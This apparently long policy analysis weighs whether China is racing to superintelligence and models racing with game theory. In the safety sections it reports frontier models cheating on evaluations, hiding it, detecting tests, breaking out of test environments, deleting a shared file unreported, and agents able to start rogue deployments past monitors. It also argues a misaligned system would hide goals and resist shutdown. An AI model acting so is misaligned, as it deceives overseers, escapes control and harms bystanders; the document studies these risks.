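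Qing Yuan doesn't call for a slowdown either, and recommends leaving companies reasonable room to experiment, setting red lines that nobody may cross, and keeping AI under human control. Because trust is low, Qing Yuan proposes that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This is a cautious way to build trust, but cooperation on these subjects won't do much to stop an intelligence explosion. If the forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 are anywhere near right, there may not be time to work up to the harder subjects.

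The article also had diplomatic uses. It appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and it criticises repeated unilateral export controls for damaging trust between the major powers. Two years earlier, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan, 2024) had found that Beijing's concern about AI safety was growing but remained tied to geopolitical competition. The *Qiushi* article fits that description, since its author could sincerely fear superintelligence and also want the United States to sell China more chips.

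The article supports both those who think China is racing and those who think it isn't. A leadership that takes an intelligence explosion seriously has reason to cooperate, but also reason to fear what happens if the United States builds superintelligence first, much as OpenAI's founders feared Google. It now looks less likely that China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do, a possibility Katzke and Futerman considered.

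### The dispute over China's aims

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They find that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and suspect that some Americans exaggerate the threat while others sincerely believe in it. They also warn that the story could become true, because China may feel compelled to race if American leaders keep acting on it.

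The opposing case rests partly on Xi's statements. In April 2025 he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, points out that he gave frontier breakthroughs as much weight as practical uses, and thinks his remarks as far back as 2018 presupposed an ambition to build AGI, though he didn't use the term. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, goes further and judges that both countries almost certainly see leading the race to AGI as critical to their national security.

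This evidence shows that China wants to lead in AI, which few people dispute, but not that it wants to build superintelligence first. Xi's phrases about seizing opportunities could also apply to other technologies, such as electric cars. Yu Xiaohui (2026), who heads a state research institute, wrote in *Qiushi* in May that new-generation AI is a strategic question for China. But a government can call a technology strategic because it wants faster economic growth or a stronger army.

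Qian makes a better argument against complacency. Western analysts look for Chinese documents that mention AGI or recursive self-improvement, but Chinese labs may do the same work under other names, as MiniMax and the Shanghai Innovation Institute did. Analysts who look only at official language could therefore miss a race in its early stages. They could also raise a false alarm, since "AGI" in a document may refer to robots.

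Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rendall and colleagues have the stronger case about the Chinese state's behavior so far. Their case is weaker on Chinese companies, which are now openly interested in self-improving AI. No one can say with confidence what the state will do if that work succeeds.

### How to tell what China is doing

China might join the race to superintelligence late, once its leaders are convinced it is worth pursuing. It might already be racing in secret. Or it might want something else, such as a richer economy and AI that the rest of the world depends on. These possibilities are hard to tell apart at the moment, because a country without enough chips to race looks much like one that doesn't want to.

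If China were becoming a late racer, the government would probably start concentrating its resources. It might take scarce chips from companies that run chatbots and shopping services and give them to one or two frontier labs. It might replace the word "explore" in its plans with a deadline. The leading labs might stop publishing their models, although they could do that simply to make more money.

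A secret project would be harder to detect, but it would still need chips, electricity and talented people. Analysts could look for large data centres with no obvious customers, or for well-known researchers who stop publishing and no longer say where they work. The staff of Qiyuan Lab are a small example of such researchers, but a project on this scale would need far more of them. Because China is short of chips, a large secret project would probably also slow down its publicly known AI companies. But Moonshot already expects longer gaps between its models because of the new American rule, so a slowdown in 2027 could have either cause.

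How China used additional chips would be the clearest evidence of whether it wants something other than superintelligence. If Chinese companies could buy as many chips as they liked, and the government still encouraged them to use most of the new computing power to run AI in factories and hospitals, then AI Plus would reflect a real preference and not just a shortage of chips. If the government directed most of that power to a few enormous training runs, its earlier focus on applications would look like a result of scarcity.

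A Chinese model as capable as Mythos may provide an earlier test of whether Beijing is racing. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, told Elon Musk that China would have one by the end of the year. ChinaTalk asks whether Xi would then license such models, lock them down or let companies release them freely. Z.ai has already published the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities, which it would not do if China were racing in secret. If Beijing blocks a later release, its next step will be better evidence of its motives than the ban. A government frightened of the risks would also make the lab slow down its training, whereas a racing government would keep the model for itself and give the lab more chips.

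## The argument that it does not matter which country wins

Nobody outside China can be sure whether its leaders are racing to superintelligence. One argument holds that American policy shouldn't depend on the answer, because a superintelligence that nobody could control would be just as dangerous to Americans if an American company built it. The argument has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence.
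2. A superintelligence that was not aligned would escape the control of whoever built it.
3. The harm would reach everyone, including people in the builder's own country.
4. So until someone learns how to control superintelligence, it doesn't matter who builds it first.

Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* made a version of this argument in about 2023, when Chinese language models seemed to be one to three years behind American ones. The essay concluded that who was ahead was not the most important question, because believing they were in a race could by itself lead companies and governments to neglect safety.

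### Why the builder might lose control

Developers train AI systems by rewarding good results, which shapes what a system does but does not determine why it does it. The Harvard essay gives the example of an AI that seems to have learned to pick strawberries but has learned to pick the nearest red object. Nobody notices the difference until the AI works in a field that also has red peppers. Rendall and colleagues add that developers may reward the wrong thing, and that some systems already knowingly break rules to earn their reward.

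The second step relies on the idea that a system could pursue almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody switched it off. A misaligned superintelligence would therefore have reason to hide its goals and resist correction. It could copy itself to other computers or persuade people to leave it running. It wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone to do this. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. The third step follows fairly easily, since a system that took land and energy for its own purposes would have no reason to spare the country that built it.

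The second step is the easiest to doubt. The first system to surpass people might do so only slightly, and people would have other AI systems to help monitor it. Experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a misaligned system before it became too powerful to stop. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

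The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the four steps, that every likely builder has about the same chance of losing control. If one country were much better at alignment than the other, it would matter a great deal which finished first.

### Near-certain catastrophe or a large risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the strongest form of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that it does not matter which country wins, because any group that built superintelligence with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. In their view, AI systems end up with goals that nobody chose because companies grow them through training instead of designing them piece by piece. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they would get no second attempt with a system that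 could overpower humanity.

Rendall and colleagues make a more moderate case. They think a race would expose the United States to three dangers:

- **Losing the race.** At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States.
- **War.** Besides making each side fear the other's progress, a race would encourage armed forces to automate more decisions, which would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A country that was falling behind might even let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision.
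- **Losing control of superintelligence.** Unlike the first two, this danger has no precedent in earlier arms races, and it could be far worse than either.

They don't think catastrophe is a foregone conclusion, only that the risk is too serious to ignore.

A moderate risk of losing control doesn't make it irrelevant which country wins. If the first superintelligence had a 99 percent chance of escaping control, the winner's nationality would matter in only one case in a hundred, but if the chance were 20 percent, it would matter in four cases out of five. Even at 20 percent, reducing the danger may be worth more than improving the odds of winning.

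Suppose an American superintelligence under human control would be worth 100, a Chinese one 40, and a loss of control nothing. With a 20 percent risk of losing control and even odds of either country winning, the expected value is 56. If racing raised the American odds to 60 percent without adding any risk, the value would rise to about 61. But if racing also pushed the risk above about 26 percent, it would be worse than not racing. Someone who thought a Chinese victory was as bad as a loss of control would accept a risk of up to 33 percent for the same improvement in the odds. So the moderate case depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be and how much danger a race would add.

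### How racing adds to the danger

A race leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* considers a race that doubles the speed of AI development. Researchers would then have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their safety work, before a more capable one replaced it. Competition would also divert people and computing power from safety research.

Racing also makes safety tests less useful. The paper borrows a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which there is a limit to how capable a system a developer can build safely. Development is safe as long as the developer's most capable system stays within that limit. Tests can warn the developer that it is about to exceed the limit, but the warning helps little if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

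Secrecy adds to the problem, because a country that hides its research to stop a rival from copying it must also hide it from its own public. This makes it harder for citizens and legislators to judge the risks. New laws and international agreements also take time, however fast the technology moves.

Finally, the least cautious developer may determine the risk for everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. Developers use similar tests and would probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but it would still rise as more developers joined. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse, and Rendall and colleagues apply it to countries as well as companies.

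Supporters of fast development reply that alignment research needs capable AI, both to study and to help with the research. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this is partly true. But with slower development, researchers would still get every generation of models, only later, and would have longer to work with each one. The drawback is that people would also wait longer for new medicines and other benefits.

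Even if AI systems were aligned, meaning that each did what its owner wanted, competition could lead people to hand over more and more decisions to them until people could no longer take those decisions back. This could happen whichever country was ahead. But an aligned superintelligence would also give its owner enormous power to misuse, so solving alignment would make it more important which country wins.

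### How likely a loss of control is

The largest survey of AI researchers on this subject dates from 2023, before AI agents could work alone for long, so its results are now mainly of historical interest. Rendall and colleagues report that about 40 percent of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. In a smaller survey that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 percent of 111 AI experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Many experts therefore hold views about loss of control without knowing one of the main arguments that it could happen.

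In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would make no exception for any country and would last until there was strong public support for lifting it and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed it. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The signatures show that the concern is respectable and crosses party lines, but they don't measure the risk, and someone could sign without sharing Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty.

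Tests are better evidence about the systems that exist now. Britain's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). In the cybersecurity evaluations, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). Some searched the internet for answers, and others attacked systems outside the task. The models didn't always admit to cheating when researchers asked, and reading their written reasoning didn't reveal every case.

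Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models from both companies broke into real organisations' systems during safety tests. After a similar incident at AISI, researchers weren't sure when, or whether, the agent had understood that its actions were real. Nobody had told the models in that test to stay off the internet, so the people who set it up were partly at fault.

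METR studied a risk closer to loss of control by assessing whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their company's knowledge or permission. According to a summary in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal one. Monitoring systems caught more than 80 percent of attempts in artificial scenarios, but that is reassuring only if the attempts they missed would do little harm.

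The harm outside tests has been small so far. *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects more than three thousand cases in which AI systems in ordinary use gamed their tasks, the worst of which cost thousands of dollars. According to the essay, the harm has been small because people currently give AI small jobs, and it is likely to grow as the jobs get bigger.

All this is good evidence for the first step of the argument, because it shows that the leading developers can't reliably make even today's models follow simple rules. It is much weaker evidence for the second step, because a system that can break out of a badly sealed test may still be unable to resist every attempt to shut it down. The evidence justifies taking a loss of control seriously, as Rendall and colleagues do, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that it will happen.

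### Whether builders are alike

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave in safety tests. It includes a test of reward hacking, which means finding a shortcut to a good score instead of doing the task properly. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

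| Model | Developer's country | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | United States | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | United States | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | United States | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | United States | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models, including ones from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot | United States and China | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | United States | 50.9% |
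| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | United States | 62.8% |

Nationality is a poor guide to how AI developers differ. The best and worst models are both American, and Google's models alone span most of the range between them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than competitors") reports that the models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for cheating, but so was the one from Nvidia, an American company.

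A supporter of racing could fairly reply that the averages don't matter. The American companies most likely to build superintelligence first are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their newest flagship models cheat less than any Chinese model in the test. On this measure, a victory for these companies looks safer than a Chinese victory.

But some of that difference may be temporary. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, not far below the best open-weight model, while its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1 percent. Chinese models are six to nine months behind in capability, and they may be behind on cheating too. A fairer comparison would match each Chinese model with an American one of similar ability. The margins of error are also wide, and the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

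Other tests of Chinese models don't show a consistent national difference. A small audit by the US government's testing centre, published by its parent agency, NIST, checked whether models had found answers to any of 40 cybersecurity tasks online. It identified three cases from OpenAI's GPT-5 and one from its o3, but none from the DeepSeek and Alibaba models. Those models are now old, and four cases are too few to support a ranking.

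More recent Chinese models have misbehaved in much the same ways as American ones. The security firm Irregular found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 violated instructions during the firm's tests (Pogorelec, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a British government testing environment, after similar incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (*China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns*, 2026).

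Company policies also differ more within countries than between them. The Future of Life Institute regularly asks outside experts to grade AI companies on safety. In summer 2026, Anthropic came first of nine companies, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed (eWeek, *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*). The institute concludes in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one".

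The institute behind the index campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it isn't neutral about the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers relied largely on public documents and a survey that four companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, didn't answer. The grades therefore depend partly on how much a company discloses. A company could be careful in private and still fail, or get a good grade for policies it doesn't follow.

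The grades for existential safety, which cover preparations for controlling much more powerful AI, are the most relevant to superintelligence. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) gave each of the three leading American companies a D and the other five companies, including all three Chinese ones, an F. Existential safety was still the weakest category in summer 2026. The leaders are better prepared than the rest, but if these grades are roughly right, no company is close to ready.

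### What cheating rates reveal about catastrophe

A model that cheats on small tasks might have a more general problem. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such a model is also a worry when more is at stake. Research that Anthropic published in August supports this. According to Faisal, it found that models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Gray Swan likewise lists its cheating test under loss of control.

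But nobody can convert a cheating rate into a chance of catastrophe. A model that cheats half the time may do little harm if people can catch and correct it, while a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe by defying its developers just once. Low rates also become less reassuring as companies use more agents. At 0.8 percent, a million tasks like Gray Swan's would produce about 8,000 cases of cheating, though most real tasks are less likely to elicit cheating than tasks designed to test for it.

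A good score on a safety test could also mean that the model recognised the test. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing that they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these Chinese models. A misaligned superintelligence that wanted to avoid correction would presumably not cheat on any test, so the most dangerous system could have the best score.

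The rates are therefore more useful for comparing developers' present methods than for predicting what a superintelligence would do. By this measure, some companies are much better than others at getting current models to behave. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute whether that skill will carry over to systems more capable than the people checking them, and no test of a current model can settle the question.

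### Whether the outcome depends on the builder's choices

If Amodei is right that the risk of losing control of a model isn't fixed, it matters who builds it. On this view, the risk depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can see what happens inside it, and whether they are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Amodei is largely right about today's models. AISI thinks cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, not just on how capable it is, and the cheating rate of Anthropic's Opus fell by more than two thirds between two versions. These results count against any claim that developers' choices make no difference. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that progress on systems people can still correct does not guarantee success with a system they can't correct. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic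 would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

If Amodei is right, the last step of the argument is false as it stands, because it would matter who built superintelligence first. But it would matter mainly because some developers are more careful than others, and a developer's nationality is a poor guide to how careful it is. An American government that wanted the safest winner would have as much reason to worry about its own least careful companies as about China's. It would also want Chinese developers to get better at alignment, since Americans would suffer from their mistakes. Some Chinese researchers are already working on the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, assessed the risks of frontier models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026).

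National institutions might still affect how careful developers are. A free press and independent courts make it harder for American companies to hide accidents, while the Chinese government could probably order its companies to stop more quickly than the US government could. It isn't obvious which advantage would matter more in an emergency. A race also makes developers in both countries less willing to hold a model back, and Amodei considers that willingness essential.

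### Whether superintelligence is too vague to reason about

Fearon's complaint that nobody can usefully define superintelligence applies to this argument too. If Fearon is right, claims about what superintelligence would do may be little more than speculation.

Even without a full description of superintelligence, the argument applies to any system that can pursue its goals over a long period and defeat people's attempts to correct it or switch it off. Researchers can already test weaker versions of both abilities, as METR did. They can't say exactly how capable a system would have to be before nobody could stop it, which is a reason to approach that point slowly.

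Vagueness also weakens the case for racing. If nobody can say what a superintelligence would do, nobody can be confident that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon doubts both the danger and the advantage, which is consistent. A government that dismissed the danger as science fiction while spending heavily to gain the advantage would be contradicting itself.

The complaint does have force against precise numbers. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent and Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty both rest on judgements about a kind of system that nobody has observed. Rendall and colleagues need much less precision, because a risk of even a few percent could outweigh a modest improvement in the odds of winning, provided that racing adds to the risk.

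## How the two concerns interact in models of a race

Racing makes a catastrophe more likely, but the danger of catastrophe also makes racing less attractive. Considering only one of these effects can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can handle both at once. Its models are much too simple to predict what the United States and China will do, but they show which assumptions lead to a race.

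### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that became the starting point for much later work, and a journal published it in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and four things matter:

- Capability is a team's skill at building AI. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
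- Safety, s, is the team's own choice, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. What the losers chose makes no difference.
- Enmity, e, measures how much worse a rival's win is than one's own. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e. If e is 0 it doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

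The maximum µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If µ is 10, a team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution, which will rarely change the result. If µ is 0.5, a team with no precautions always beats a completely safe one.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. When no team can do better by changing only its own choice, they have reached what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Suppose that there are n teams, and that none of them knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster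 for nothing. That costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. More enmity and more teams both make everyone less careful.

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25 percent.

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which is x/2 here. The weakest teams choose the least safety because they have little hope of winning otherwise. The risk doubles to 50 percent.

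If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. A leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it were any more careful, a rival taking no precautions would overtake it. The teams are often close together, and the average risk is 52 percent.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster when µ is 1.5:

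| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Adding teams can make a race safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Under these conditions, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are more competitors.

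These percentages aren't forecasts, since nobody knows the value of µ for AI. The model also assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, and that a team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that anyone can do this with present methods. If they're right, the risk would stay far above zero even at low enmity, whereas in the table it falls close to zero.

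### How much a small lead is worth

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, but research also depends on luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds decisiveness, a measure of how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. A country whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1, 73 percent when it is 5 and 88 percent when it is 10.

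Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead can decide them, because cutting corners then improves a country's chances of winning enough to make the risk more attractive.

Decisiveness also affects whether openness makes a race safer. Two countries that learn about each other's progress may find that they are far apart, which gives the one behind less reason to gamble, or that they are nearly level, which leads both to drop their precautions to get ahead. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues graph, with an enmity of 0.9, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below 6 and more dangerous above that. So Kreps's suggestion that a more open race might be safer could be right early in a race and wrong near the end.

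Cases from the Cold War suggest that learning a rival's true position can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States rushed to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had only 4. If Moscow had revealed its real numbers, Washington might have hurried less. Sputnik, however, sped up the American satellite programme. President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority, but the Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead, and the Americans launched a satellite within four months.

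These examples illustrate the reasoning but don't test it very well. The missile race was about building more weapons, not skipping safety precautions, and a failed satellite launch endangered very few people. The atomic bomb is a closer match. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long a bomb would take, had stopped publishing, and were about to spend enormous sums. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race that became more decisive and more dangerous as the research advanced.

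In the model, a race is most dangerous when decisiveness is high, rivals are close and information is public. The three leading American AI companies roughly fit this description. Recursive self-improvement might turn a small lead into a large one, their best models are similarly capable, and they can test one another's products. But they keep some models private, so they don't know one another's capabilities exactly.

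China's position is harder to classify, because a gap of six to nine months could count as either large or small. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when countries deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe, finds that a country that is behind will usually wait until it has caught up if it and its rival are only moderately hostile. If they are very hostile and it is close behind, it may risk cutting corners on safety to try to get ahead.

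Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider what happens if the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each country then benefits less from its own precautions, because its rival's carelessness may cause a disaster anyway, so both take fewer precautions.

### Two countries deciding whether to race

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Two countries can each hold back or race. Holding back means still building superintelligence, but slowly and carefully. Each country values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at v and a catastrophe at 0, so v equals 1 minus enmity. If both hold back, the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent and each wins half the time. If one races alone, it wins 95 percent of the time, but the risk of catastrophe becomes r.

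Suppose v is 0.4, so that a rival's safe win is well short of one's own but much better than catastrophe. Holding back together is worth 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.63 to each country. Racing alone is worth (1 − r) × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4), or 0.97(1 − r), which is less than 0.63 once r is above about 35 percent.

That threshold depends heavily on how bad it would be to lose:

| Value of a rival's safe win (v) | Both hold back | Race alone | Temptation ends when r exceeds |
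|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 0.45 | 0.95(1 − r) | 53% |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.97(1 − r) | 35% |
| 1 (as good as one's own) | 0.90 | 1 − r | 10% |

A country that doesn't care who wins has no reason to accept extra danger, but one that sees defeat as being as bad as extinction would accept a risk of more than one in two. Rendall and colleagues think real officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of catastrophe if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

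The full set of payoffs, with v at 0.4, looks like this for two levels of danger:

| Your country | The other country | Your payoff at lower risk (20% if one races, 30% if both do) | Your payoff at higher risk (40% if one races, 50% if both do) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Races | Holds back | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| Holds back | Races | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Races | Races | 0.49 | 0.35 |

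At the lower risk, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If one country holds back, the other gets 0.78 by racing and 0.63 by holding back. If one country races, the other gets 0.49 by racing and 0.34 by holding back. Both therefore race and get 0.49, although both would get 0.63 if neither raced. Trust doesn't solve this problem, because each country would do better by racing even if it were certain that the other would hold back.

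At the higher risk, the two countries are in a stag hunt, a game named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. If the other country holds back, holding back is now better, by 0.63 to 0.58. But if the other country races, racing is still better, by 0.35 to 0.26. Two outcomes are therefore stable, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do.

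With these numbers, a country should hold back only if it is at least 66 percent sure that the other will. If the danger rose to 50 percent with one country racing and 60 percent with both, 31 percent would be enough. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race would be, the less sure each side needs to be of the other's restraint. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, both racing 1 and holding back alone 0, so a country would need to be only about 11 percent sure. Such a low figure depends on mutual restraint being five times as good as racing unopposed, a ratio that someone who feared a permanent dictatorship would dispute.

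### What each side believes

Governments act on their estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. Suppose the real risk is the higher one in the table, and Chinese leaders know this, but American leaders believe it is the lower one. The Americans race regardless of what they expect China to do. The Chinese would have held back if the Americans had, but they can see that the Americans won't, so they race too. Both countries end up with 0.35 instead of 0.63, even though only one of them misjudged the risk. Rendall and colleagues point out that even responsible people disagree about what is safe.

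A government may also accept an estimate of the risk but give it little weight. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma because defeat by a rival is an immediate threat while misalignment is a future one. Leaders who think this way will act as if r were lower than they believe it is.

Fear of the rival can also outweigh fear of catastrophe. At the higher risk, with v at 0.4, each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. If Americans came to think a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction, v would fall to 0. Racing alone would then be worth 0.57 to the United States and mutual restraint only 0.45, so it would race even though its estimate of the danger hadn't changed. A campaign that persuades Americans to fear China more can therefore make an agreement harder to keep, even if everyone takes the risk of catastrophe seriously.

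The two countries may also have different thresholds because one of them is ahead. Roussel, Lauwaert and Swoboda (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this difference and argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. In the illustrative example, with v at 0.4, suppose the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both held back and 99 percent if it raced alone. It would no longer be tempted to race once the risk passed 20 percent, because it would probably win anyway. If the follower could raise its own chance from 20 to 70 percent by racing alone, it would be tempted until the risk reached 43 percent. At risks between 20 and 43 percent, only the follower would be tempted to race. A large American lead might therefore make Washington more willing to slow down and Beijing less willing.

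### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker result, in which countries race however large the catastrophe would be. The catastrophe hits both countries whichever of them causes it, so it cancels out when either compares its options.

The two-country example shows when this happens. If the rival is racing, holding back is worth 0.43(1 − r). If one reckless racer is already as dangerous as two, joining the race adds no danger and is worth 0.70(1 − r), which is more even if r is 99 percent. Fear of catastrophe therefore can't restrain a country that thinks its own choice won't change the risk.

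But the cancelling works only if a second racer adds little or nothing to the risk. If the danger is 40 percent with one racer and more than about 63 percent with two, a country does better by holding back even though its rival is racing. So a government that says it has to race because its rival is racing needs to know both how much danger there is already and how much its own entry would add. The earlier argument about a new lab joining the race also depended on this.

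Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people may well be racing, and say so, even if going fast is not in their selfish interest. Their behaviour reflects what they believe about the payoffs, and those beliefs could be wrong.

### If holding back means stopping

In the example so far, somebody eventually builds superintelligence even if both countries are careful. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers an agreement not to build it at all. If neither side builds, nothing changes for either. If only one builds, it either wins, which is worth W, or causes a catastrophe, which is a loss of D. If the chance of catastrophe is q, building alone is worth (1 − q)W − qD, so not building is better once q is greater than W/(W + D).

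If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post concludes that several leaders of AI companies already believe the risk is high enough to make an agreement possible in principle, since Amodei and Musk have both put it at 10 percent or more.

One reader objected that winning might be worth far more than this assumes. A leader who thinks superintelligence could cure ageing might see it as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely. That would raise the threshold, perhaps by a lot. The objection applies to heads of companies at least as much as to governments.

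The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AI unless the risk of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but Ash says safety advocates' own view implies that building superintelligence is the same act as using it. A country that kept its promise not to build would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a superintelligence that worked.

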